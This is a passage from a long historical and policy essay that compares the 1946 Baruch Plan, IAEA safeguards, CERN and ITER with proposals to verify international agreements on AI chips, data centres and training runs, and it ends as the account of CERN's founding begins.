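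An Atomic Development Authority (ADA) would not necessarily have found Iraq's secret buildings sooner, because owning the lawful plants does not reveal secret ones. It would have made more difference in Iran. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows uranium enrichment under safeguards, so after outsiders exposed Iran's undeclared work in 2002, governments spent years arguing about what its enrichment plants were for. Under the 1946 plan, any Iranian enrichment plant would have been a violation as soon as anyone found it.

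*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the IAEA with four other security arrangements: the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, the chemical weapons inspectorate, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports, and the Biological Weapons Convention. The last of these has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union secretly ran a biological weapons programme in violation of it, which defectors revealed. The United States later rejected a proposal to add verification, partly to protect companies' proprietary information.

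Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement will probably need strong verification from the start. Their cases support this, but also suggest that inspectors depend on luck and informants. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's programme, defectors exposed the Soviet one, and Iraq's was exposed only after it lost a war. Countries can also lose strong inspection rights. Under the first START treaty, American and Russian inspectors were permanently stationed at certain weapons facilities. The later New START treaty relied on periodic visits, which Russia stopped in August 2022. The IAEA cannot punish a country that refuses access and can only report the refusal to the Security Council.

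### When inspection is itself a threat

Governments may refuse inspection even when they have nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring under an arms agreement has to reveal enough for one side to trust that the other is complying, but not so much that the first side gains a military advantage. An inspector who checks a base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides will not reach an agreement, however much money it would save them.

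Coe and Vaynman set this out in a model with one state that might arm and another that watches it. When the watching state has only its own intelligence to rely on, an agreement can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a period of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. G is what the cheater gains from having the new weapons, compared with being caught and punished. Arming costs k, and δ slightly reduces the value of future gains. The left side is the cheater's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

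If secret arming has a 10 per cent chance of success and spies have a 20 per cent chance of noticing a failed attempt, the cheater has a 28 per cent chance of losing the reward. If inspectors raise the chance of noticing a failed attempt to 80 per cent, the cheater's chance of losing the reward rises to 82 per cent. Rivals would agree to inspections far more often if inspections did nothing else. But in the model, inspections can also improve the watching state's prospects in a war and worsen those of the inspected state.

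Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The obstruction then looked like evidence of hidden weapons and contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted general arms inspections for fear of exposing its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The great powers did agree to limit large warships, which each could count through espionage. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

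This also helps explain why the ADA was so hard to accept. It would have given foreigners a right to explore Soviet territory when only the United States had the bomb. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that rivals do sometimes accept intensive verification, especially when political change in one of them creates uncertainty. Governments that had expected deception may then decide that an agreement is worth the risk.

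How serious the trade-off is for AI depends on what inspectors would see. Counting chips reveals the size and location of a data centre, which satellites often show anyway. An inspector with access to the computers might learn how a model works, what the armed forces use it for, or a training method short enough to fit on a single page. Much of the technical work on AI verification is about proving compliance without revealing these things.

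### Openness at CERN and ITER

CERN and ITER avoid this problem because their members have little to hide there. CERN does not send inspectors to its members to look for misuse. The members can see whether the laboratory keeps to its ban on military work because their own scientists work there and the results are public. The consultants had hoped for something similar from the ADA's international staff, who would have known the plants from working in them.

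Article 20 of the ITER Agreement allows the ITER Organization and its members to use material, equipment and technology from the project only for peaceful purposes, and forbids them to pass any of it to others for nuclear weapons. The clause has some practical importance because ITER will burn tritium, which can also increase the power of a nuclear bomb. But the article leaves members free to use whatever they develop independently. It requires them to implement the rule transparently and consult each other about problems, but it does not set up an inspectorate.

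Both arrangements cover only the project itself, and they are adequate for that. An AI laboratory could copy the mixed staff, and its members would then know a good deal about what it was building. The publication rule would be harder to copy, because a published method or model might help the developers that the members were worried about.

### What an AI agency could count

The obvious things for an AI agency to track are chips, data centres, training runs and models. Of these, chips are most like nuclear material. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the amount of computation used to train frontier AI has doubled about every six months for a decade, and the equipment takes up enough space to be easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Chips are also easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate objects. An inspector can number and count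 them, so a shortfall can't be put down to measurement error, as it can with plutonium.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help countries share the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement would support it by barring exports of advanced chips to countries whose rules the agency had not certified. Governments would first register each chip, then use random audits to track who owns it, and later build checks into the chips themselves. An auditor could also send a chip a coded challenge that it can answer in time only if it is not busy with other work. This would show the auditor whether the chip was in use, but not what it was being used for.

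Belfield points out that the supply of AI chips is more concentrated than that of nuclear goods. Each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Zaidi and Dafoe had earlier listed verification among the ways nuclear technology was easier to control than AI, because outsiders can detect a bomb test or a missile deployment. The two views are compatible, since governments can probably track new AI chips more easily than they could uranium, but it is harder to know from outside how the chips are used.

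A government could evade a registry by buying chips before it took effect, smuggling them, or renting computing power abroad under another name. Export controls offer a chance to practise detecting such evasion. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) covers video inspections of data centres, audits of what cloud companies rent out, and checks on whether a customer's stated use of chips fits its line of business. Verifiers can use these methods to detect a violation, but somebody else has to act on it.

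Model weights are much harder to track because the equation for missing material does not work for them. A thief can copy a model and leave the original intact, so the theft does not reduce the closing stock as a theft of plutonium would. An agency could own every lawful copy of a dangerous model and still not know that another existed. It would have to rely on security at the data centre and on the large number of chips needed to run a large model for many users.

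Inspectors would have even less to count when verifying limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from the problem that AI would keep improving through better data and algorithms if governments controlled only chips. For now, few people can do this research and they need computing power to test their ideas, so an agency would at least know where to look. This will become less true as AI systems do more of the research.

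### Finding hidden data centres

A treaty can preserve the ADA's clear danger signal without requiring ownership. It can let companies keep their chips but make any large group of chips outside a registered site illegal, whatever the owner uses it for. Inspectors would then not have to judge the owner's intentions. This is probably the most useful idea that AI proposals can borrow from 1946. Someone would still have to find the illegal sites, which is the problem the consultants had with secret mines.

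Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight AI verification proposals by purpose. They found that the proposals focus more on preventing violations at known sites than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They then asked how small a data centre could be before each method failed. They measured size in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

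| Size in H100-equivalents | Power use | Cooling equipment visible from outside | Chance of detection if nobody tries to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building this small | Good, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those at a hospital or hotel | Much lower |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning, or none that stands out; fits in a 12-metre container | Very low |

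The figure of 10,000 comes mostly from one open study, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the table assumes no one is hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government could conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult. Electricity records are of limited help, because cryptocurrency mines and some factories also draw a lot of power day and night.

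Strict agreements would be hard to verify by satellite. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring for anything above 16 H100s, about one six-hundredth of the size that satellites can reliably find. Enforcing it would therefore depend mainly on tracking chips from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think this could work for new chips, since TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced ones and only three firms supply the special memory they need. Inspectors could stop production if they had to.

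Existing chips are the bigger gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, which would still leave about a million unaccounted for. This uncertainty of about 5 per cent is worse than the IAEA's at a plutonium plant, but better sales records can reduce it, whereas the error at a plutonium plant comes from the measurement itself.

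The number of chips a violation takes also matters. Four of the eight proposals ban training runs above a set limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. Breaking the highest limit takes a thousand times as much computation as breaking the lowest, so a cheater needs more chips or more time. But as algorithms improve, an agency would eventually have to lower its limit and look for smaller sites. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who might report them, and informants exposed the Iranian and Soviet programmes.

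### Checking what known chips are doing

An agency that has found the chips still needs to know what they are computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, describes inspectors who would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure that none left. The cameras would show that the chips were still there, but not what they were computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

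Many agreements would allow people to use existing models but forbid them to train more powerful ones. Training usually requires far more data exchange between chips than ordinary use does. *Article VII*, part of a draft treaty on superintelligence, relies on this difference, because chips connected by slow cables could still run existing models but would be of little use for large-scale training. A developer might get around the slow cables with training methods that need less communication, and researchers are already working on such methods for commercial reasons.

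Another approach is to record the data that enters and leaves groups of chips. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices on the network that would do this. The operator would commit to the records in advance, so that nobody could change them afterwards. The verifier would then repeat a random sample of the computations on isolated machines to check whether the results matched.

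Random sampling works well because a training run consists of so many steps. Suppose an illegal run involves 5,000 separately recorded computations and the verifier checks one in a thousand at random. The chance of missing all of them is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 per cent. This figure holds only if the devices record everything and the verifier can recognise forbidden work in a sample. A cheater would therefore try to send data over an unrecorded connection or make training look like permitted use.

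Rivals also have to trust the recording equipment, but each will suspect chips made by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to remove the need for a processor that both sides trust. It covers only how to record the traffic reliably, not hidden data centres or whether the declared work obeys the rules.

It is uncertain how soon all of this could be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford University, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to install special hardware and build a data centre that both sides had verified. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* recommends building test sites and a first fully verifiable data centre. The IAEA had decades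 to improve its methods on working plants, but AI inspectors would have to learn on machines that companies replace every few years.

### The AI 2040 plan

*Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, combines many of these measures. The group's forecasters think that companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within ten years. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and they delay superintelligence until 2040.

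*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains how two governments that expect each other to cheat could make the agreement. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones through sales records and by looking for large data centres, and move nearly all of them to licensed sites that both could audit. Companies would continue to train and sell AI there, below a limit that the governments would raise together. Connections to the outside would be so slow that copying a model over them would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices.

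The forecasters estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. The plan assumes that a cheater would use all of its hidden chips to build dangerous military AI and would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. By then the participants should have used the agreement to make advanced AI safe. They cannot wait much longer, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let someone train a dangerous system on a few scattered computers.

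The verification system's success depends heavily on that ten-year estimate. If a hidden project needed only three years, the same system would fail, even if it found just as many chips. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that its forecasters still have "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects and that members of their team had different intuitions.

Plan A also goes further than CERN in openness, since it would make all AI research public. Governments could then see what every developer was doing, and dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders, which would reduce the fear that one of them would dominate. But a secret project could also read the research and apply the world's best methods to its few chips. Openness would therefore make the hidden 1.5 per cent more dangerous, even while it reassured everyone about the licensed sites.

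The plan treats vulnerability to attack as an advantage. It aims for "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's data centres if the agreement broke down. Coe and Vaynman say one reason governments refuse inspection is that it could help an attacker. Under this plan, both sides would accept that danger because it was mutual, much as the hosts of ADA plants would have accepted each other's ability to make bombs. The consultants of 1946 could count on a government needing a year or more after seizing a plant to make a useful number of weapons. A government that seized a working data centre could start using the chips almost immediately, so its rivals might have only days to decide whether to attack.

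## Stages and sanctions: why the Baruch Plan was never agreed

The American and Soviet governments never got far enough in 1946 to try any inspection system because they could not agree on who should take the first risky step or who would punish a country that cheated. American planners tried to limit the risk with *stages*, a set order in which countries would reveal information, admit inspectors and give up weapons or plants. Every American plan with stages left the bombs until last, while the Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy them first.

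### From Bohr to Baruch, 1944 to 1946

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the question of international control more than a year before Hiroshima. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and President Roosevelt in August, and wrote a memorandum for Roosevelt between the two meetings. Bohr wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start talks before an arms race began. Under his proposal, countries would exchange all their scientific information and get some guarantee of common security. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he gave no details about stages, verification or what would happen to existing weapons and factories. He left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impression, but Roosevelt had mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

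Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior managers of American wartime science, wrote to the Secretary of War in September 1944 to warn that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. They suggested sharing scientific information freely and having an international organisation carry out inspections, while the United States kept its manufacturing and military details secret. As they had warned, the Soviet Union tested its bomb four years after the first American test, much sooner than most officials had expected.

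Bush wrote the first plan with stages in November 1945. A UN agency would begin by spreading scientific information and giving scientists access to basic research. A UN inspection system would follow, and countries would gradually exchange information about their raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret practical knowledge. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only after these steps. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had taken a harder line but adopted a version of the plan after he found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with Moscow.

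Two State Department officials, Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, led the committee that turned Bush's memorandum into official policy in December. They made one important change, letting countries begin a stage before completing the previous one. This would have made the process faster but weakened the main protection that stages offer. Byrnes took the plan to a conference in Moscow and left out key passages about stages. Truman was angry, and Byrnes had to put them back.

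The General Assembly set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) the following month and told it to work in separate stages, the completion of each to create "the necessary confidence of the world" before the next began, as quoted in the commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946).

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 also left the bombs until the end. The United States would gradually release information and hand over its plants, and would continue its own atomic work until the Atomic Development Authority (ADA) existed. The report did not specify when the United States would stop making bombs, or whether the UN would destroy the existing ones or keep them. Zaidi and Dafoe think this vagueness was probably deliberate. Some Americans wanted to destroy all the bombs, while others wanted the UN to use them to keep the peace.

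Truman appointed Baruch that month, largely because Congress and conservative opinion would accept him. He also gave Baruch the power to make policy, which weakened the State Department and the government's own atomic experts. Baruch chose friends and associates as advisers, most of whom knew little about the subject, and he refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants' report. Relations with Moscow were also getting worse. In February and March the public learned of a Soviet spy ring, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech.

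### The American and Soviet offers

Baruch's plan of 14 June began with a survey of raw materials that would have covered the Soviet Union's uranium and thorium. The United States would not have given up anything comparable at that point. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have collected the information and then abandoned the process without losing much. *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, asked why the Americans could go on making bombs during most of the transition.

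Gromyko's counterproposal of 19 June reversed the order. Countries would sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy any they had within three months of its taking effect. Since only the United States had any, it would have disarmed before a working inspection system existed.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | Survey of raw materials, including the Soviet Union's | Treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons |
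| **American bombs** | Given up at the end, once controls were working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| **Body in charge** | The ADA | Two UN committees under the Security Council, one for exchanging information and one for compliance |
| **Punishment** | Fixed in advance and swift; might include atomic attack | Left to each country's own laws |
| **Veto** | None over punishment | Applies to all atomic matters |

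The Soviet plan was weakest on punishment. Gromyko wanted the treaty to treat violations as crimes against humanity, but he left the penalties to each country's own laws. A government that built a secret bomb would therefore have been responsible for punishing itself.

Soviet speakers argued for years that a ban on atomic weapons should come before controls. The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948) records Dmitry Manuilsky, who represented Soviet Ukraine, arguing that the danger came from people who ordered others to build and drop bombs, not from uranium or factories themselves, so a treaty should forbid those acts first. He pointed out that nobody had insisted on controlling the whole chemical industry before banning chemical warfare. He compared the Americans to Chicago butchers who, when told to stop slaughtering cattle, demanded controls on the ore used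 to make knives.

The comparison with chemical weapons is weaker than it sounds, because the 1925 ban covered only the use of poison gas, and many countries kept stocks to retaliate with. Gromyko was asking the United States to destroy its atomic bombs. Colombia's delegate replied to Manuilsky that, without a control organ already in place, he could not see how anyone would check that the bombs were gone. He added that the General Assembly's original instructions to the UNAEC had listed control of atomic energy before the elimination of weapons.

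The veto got more public attention than the stages did. Baruch argued that a permanent member of the Security Council could break the treaty and then use its veto to block its own punishment. The Soviet government had reason to worry about losing the veto, because the United States and its allies had a majority in the Council and could then have declared the Soviet Union a violator and lawfully punished it. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote in 1946 that any international control organisation would in reality probably be American.

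Several prominent Americans, including Acheson, the newspaper columnist Walter Lippmann and Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace, thought the veto was the wrong issue for Baruch to focus on. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the UN would collapse with or without the veto. Wallace pointed out that the other countries would then be free to take whatever action they thought necessary, including war, without the Council's permission. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto had almost no strategic value.

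This seems right about an open violation by a great power. The United States was therefore asking for something that was of little practical use to it and that the Soviet Union considered a threat. Baruch also had little room to compromise, because he had told the American public so often that removing the veto over sanctions was vital.

### Why the order of steps mattered

A simple example shows why each government rejected the other's order. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody in 1946 made such a calculation. Let V be the value of a completed deal to a country, L its loss if the deal is abandoned, and p the chance that the other side quits midway. The country joins only if

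(1 − p)V > pL

which is the same as p < V / (V + L).

Suppose a completed deal is worth 10 to each country. A country that would lose 40 if the other side quit can accept the deal only if the chance of that happening is below 10/50, or 20 per cent. A country that would lose only 2 can accept a chance of up to 10/12, or about 83 per cent.

| Order of steps | American loss if the Soviet Union quits | Highest risk the US accepts | Soviet loss if the US quits | Highest risk the Soviet Union accepts |
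|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet resources first, American bombs last | 2 | 83% | 40 | 20% |
| American bombs first, inspection later | 40 | 20% | 2 | 83% |
| Small steps in turn, with equal risks | 10 | 50% | 10 | 50% |

If each government sees a 30 per cent chance that the other will quit, the Soviet Union rejects the first order and the United States rejects the second. Both accept the third without having to trust each other more, because each has less to lose at any one time.

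Wallace described the real situation in similar terms in July 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium and thorium. The United States had bombs, working factories, long-range bombers and bases around half the globe. In Wallace's view, Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to show both its cards before the Americans decided whether to continue the game.

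The loss could have been severe, because a survey of Soviet resources would also have helped the United States choose what to bomb. American war planners struggled to find targets in the late 1940s because they knew so little about Soviet facilities. Some senior air force generals, including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured a preventive war before the Soviet Union could build a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to attack Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. Truman's government never adopted such a policy, but Stalin could not have known in 1946 that it wouldn't.

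An equal exchange would have been hard to arrange because the two countries had different things to give up. The United States could rebuild a bomb it had destroyed, but once the Soviet Union had revealed where its mines were, it could not make that information secret again. The order of steps also affects p, because a country that has received what it wanted and given little in return has more reason to quit. The Soviet Union could therefore reasonably have put the risk of the United States quitting above 30 per cent.

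Sanctions can reduce the risk by deterring countries from quitting. But Baruch's penalties were for countries that violated the treaty, and would have done little about a government that stopped the process by claiming that the other side had not completed a stage. Under the UNAEC's recommendations of December 1946, the commission itself would judge whether a stage was complete. This was better than leaving the decision to Washington, but the commission decided by majority vote, and the United States could usually win those votes.

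The most doubtful number in the example is V, the value Stalin placed on a completed deal. If V was just 1, he would have accepted even equal steps, with a possible loss of 10, only if the risk was below 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If he preferred having a bomb to any agreement that ruled it out, V was negative, and no order of steps would have persuaded him.

### Where the December 1946 vote took place

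The UNAEC spent the second half of 1946 in committees. In July the chairman of one of them, Herbert Evatt of Australia, listed three disagreements: whether to ban the bomb separately or as part of a general plan, what controls were necessary, and how those controls would relate to the UN. The commission's scientists found no technical reason to think that effective control was impossible. The Soviet representative voted for their report but noted that it rested on limited and incomplete information.

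In November the commission decided to report to the Security Council by the end of the year, when some of its members would leave. Baruch submitted his recommendations on 5 December and pressed for a decision. A committee discussed the draft on 27 December but could not agree on the passages about the veto. The Soviet representative took no part in the discussion.

The UNAEC voted at Lake Success, New York, on 30 December 1946. The United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, *New York Herald Tribune*). The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), reported the same result in a cable that evening.

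This vote took place in the UNAEC, which made decisions by majority, so the report passed despite the two abstentions. Some later accounts, including Zaidi and Dafoe's, place the vote in the Security Council and treat the abstentions as a veto, but twelve countries took part and the Council had only eleven members. The UNAEC consisted of those eleven countries and Canada, which probably explains the confusion.

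The countries had adopted a report with recommendations, which was still far from a treaty. The UN Atomic Energy Commission listed many questions it had yet to study, including the control agency's powers, money and staff. It also had to work out the transition to full international control. Ten countries had therefore approved the Baruch Plan's principles without settling the order of steps, the issue that divided the two main powers.

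The Security Council was still debating the report in February (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947). On 10 March all its members, including the Soviet Union, voted for a resolution that neither approved nor rejected the plan. *20 (1947). Resolution of 10 March 1947* (UN Security Council, 1947) describes any agreement so far as preliminary, because no country could finally accept one part until it had accepted the whole. The Council asked the UNAEC to continue its work, submit a second report and eventually draft treaties.

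The actual veto came on 22 June 1948, after the UNAEC had produced its second and third reports and a majority of its members wanted to suspend the talks. The United States asked the Security Council to approve the majority's plan. Nine members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Ukraine voted against. Because the Soviet Union was a permanent member, its vote defeated the resolution. Andrew McNaughton of Canada then proposed that the Council send the reports to the General Assembly. He called this a procedural matter, which could not be vetoed, but Gromyko disputed that it was procedural.

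The General Assembly pressed the countries to keep talking. Leneice Wu's 1972 study for the US Congress dates the end of the talks to November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. The Department of Energy describes the debate that continued into 1948 as "token". This fits the evidence that both governments had stopped expecting a deal long before the Soviet Union used its veto.

### Explanations for the failure

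Stalin's determination to have a bomb is the strongest single explanation for the plan's failure. He began a crash programme in August 1945, and he alone decided Soviet atomic policy. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he does not seem to have feared the bomb's destructiveness or an arms race, and he expected to catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces. He also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country and saw scientific exchange as a way to get information out of the Americans.

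The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes Soviet cables from late 1946 that show how Stalin handled the negotiations. In October, Skobeltsyn warned his superiors that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, then told the General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a device to preserve the American monopoly. On 7 November he suggested adding a call for permanent international control under the Security Council, with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved the suggestion two days later.

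The Wilson Center does not see this apparent concession as proof that Stalin wanted an agreement. He also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so he needed a reasonable alternative to the American plan. The proposal would have placed inspection under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

American officials had their own reasons not to make a generous offer. They were reducing their armed forces quickly after the war and saw the bomb as protection against a Soviet invasion of Europe. Many also expected their monopoly to last for years, which gave them little reason to give it up early. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, believed Soviet uranium was too poor and Soviet industry too backward. One American war plan assumed the monopoly would last until 1956.

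Secrecy made these judgements worse, because the people who refused to give up the bomb in 1946 greatly overestimated how many bombs the country had. In January 1946 American military planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs, when they had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were.

Espionage probably mattered less than these two causes. The discovery of Soviet spies reduced American trust, but historians disagree about how much it changed policy. Early American plans had offered scientific information as a reward for cooperation, but Stalin had less reason to bargain for it because the Soviet Union already had much of what it needed. Some of this information came from spies, and some came from the official account of the bomb project that the US government published in August 1945. The Soviet secret police had the account translated and printed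 30,000 copies.

Baruch's personality explains how the dispute was conducted better than it explains why no agreement was reached. He made an agreement less likely by turning the veto into a public test of strength, and Truman soon regretted appointing him. But a more flexible negotiator would still have represented a government that wanted to keep its bombs until the end of the process, and would still have had to negotiate with Stalin.

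Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was *overdetermined*, meaning that it had more causes than it needed, so removing one, such as the veto dispute, would have left the others in place. They also point to the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, which is that inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have seemed a mortal threat to the Soviet Union. In their view, even clear and well-informed policymaking would probably not have been enough to secure an agreement.

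Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan could have succeeded only in a very different world. The Soviet Union might have accepted a junior position, perhaps if Stalin had died in late 1945 and his successors had been more accommodating. The United States and the Soviet Union might have had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia, or roughly equal forces, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. Their leaders might have worried much more about an arms race decades ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe also include a world in which the United States stopped the Soviet nuclear programme by force, though that would not really have been an agreement.

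### The case for a different offer

The best case against this conclusion is that the United States never made the Soviet Union an offer it could safely accept. Washington could have dropped the veto clause and lost almost nothing, if Wallace and Lippmann were right. It could also have stopped making bombs during the talks and asked for only part of the survey in return. The United States had about seven bombs in January 1946 and 13 at the end of 1947, so a halt would have meant roughly six fewer bombs over two years.

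In December 1946 Gromyko conceded that inspectors could carry out their routine work under majority rule, as Molotov had already done in the General Assembly. But Gromyko told the same meeting that a ban on atomic weapons should be the first step, so Kihss was too optimistic in reporting that the veto over punishment was now "the only major item of divergence". Even so, the two sides were closer than in June, and the Americans responded by forcing a vote.

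Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. He added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Stalin may therefore have refused partly because he never saw a believable American offer to disarm. This leaves some doubt about whether a deal was impossible, though people usually cite Gromyko's certainty about Stalin as proof that it was.

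An earlier offer might have had a better chance. Stalin's crash programme began only after Hiroshima, so an approach like the one Bohr wanted in 1944 would have reached him before he made that commitment, while the United States and the Soviet Union were still fighting a common enemy. But the Soviet Union had already started a smaller bomb project and was spying on the American one, so Stalin might have placed little value on being told about the bomb.

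For 1946, the evidence favours Zaidi and Dafoe. Dropping the veto clause and exchanging smaller steps would have removed two real obstacles, but the ADA would still have needed foreign inspectors and geologists in the Soviet Union, which Stalin opposed. But the conclusion is less certain than "overdetermined" suggests. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written much less about Soviet policy than about American policy, and the case depends heavily on what Stalin would have done. The United States would have lost little by making a better offer, and doing so would have shown whether Stalin meant what he said about inspection.

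### A Baruch Plan for AI

Rufo Guerreschi coordinates the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign that began in December 2024. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) calls for a global federal organisation to manage the most serious risks of AI and share its benefits fairly. The proposal includes very strict bans and oversight, but it mainly covers how countries should write the treaty and does not set out an order of steps or any penalties.

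Guerreschi thinks ordinary treaty negotiations would certainly fail and the world cannot rely on the United States and China to write the rules alone. Other countries would refuse to obey strict bans they had not helped draft. The coalition therefore wants a constituent assembly with a deadline, modelled on the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787. The United States, China and other powerful states would have more influence than the rest and a larger share of the power and wealth from AI.

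A deadline might stop the talks from dragging on as they did between 1946 and 1949. But the historical models are less encouraging than Guerreschi suggests. The American states had just won a war together and already shared a congress. Guerreschi also cites Switzerland, which adopted its federal constitution in 1848, a year after one group of cantons defeated the other in a civil war. Neither case shows that rivals with large armies can form a federation by agreement.

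Both sides presented their proposals publicly within a week of each other in June 1946, and newspapers followed the arguments closely. This is evidence against Guerreschi's further claim that outsiders could not judge the progress of the Baruch Plan because no treaty was ever finished and published. The publicity may even have done some harm, since it made Baruch less able to back down on the veto.

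Giving the United States and China extra votes would bring back the dispute over the veto in another form. If either country could block a decision to punish it, the organisation would have the weakness that Baruch wanted to remove. If the other members could outvote that country, it would have the same reason to stay out that the Soviet Union had. The coalition would have to decide whether large states can block sanctions against themselves, which a general promise of more power leaves open.

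The order of steps might be easier to negotiate for AI than it was for the bomb. In 1946 the United States had the bomb, while the Soviet Union had only its secrets to offer in exchange. Today the United States and China both have advanced AI companies and large data centres, so they could count each other's chips at the same time or pause large training runs together. A short pause is also easier to reverse than the destruction of a bomb, because a company can keep its unfinished model and resume training later. The country that is ahead would still risk losing its lead if the other continued in secret. A sensible plan would therefore begin with short pauses and chip counts and delay any step that exposed technical secrets, because disclosure cannot be reversed.

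Other AI proposals are more specific about sanctions. Under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, exporting countries could withhold advanced chips without asking the Security Council. This avoids the veto and could work against a country that depends on imported chips. It would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced ones, and less on China as its own industry improves. Against either country, other governments would have roughly the choices Wallace described in 1946: leaving the agreement, building up their own AI programmes, or using force.

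## Founding: how CERN and ITER came to exist, and where an AI body stands

The idea for CERN came partly out of the failed talks on the Baruch Plan. François de Rose, a French diplomat, got to know Robert Oppenheimer while working on the UN Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. Oppenheimer told him that basic physics would soon cost more than any one European country could pay, and that European physicists should not have to go to America to do it. By 1954 twelve European governments had founded a laboratory together. ITER needed the agreement of rivals, and it took 22 years to get from a summit meeting to a legal organisation.

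### CERN, 1949 to 1954

Louis de Broglie, a French physicist and Nobel laureate, made the first public proposal for what became CERN. In a message to a cultural conference in Lausanne in December 1949, he called for a shared European laboratory for work too large for national ones. He left open what it should study. Raoul Dautry, the chief administrator of France's atomic energy commission, read the message aloud, so the idea had a sponsor inside a government from the start.

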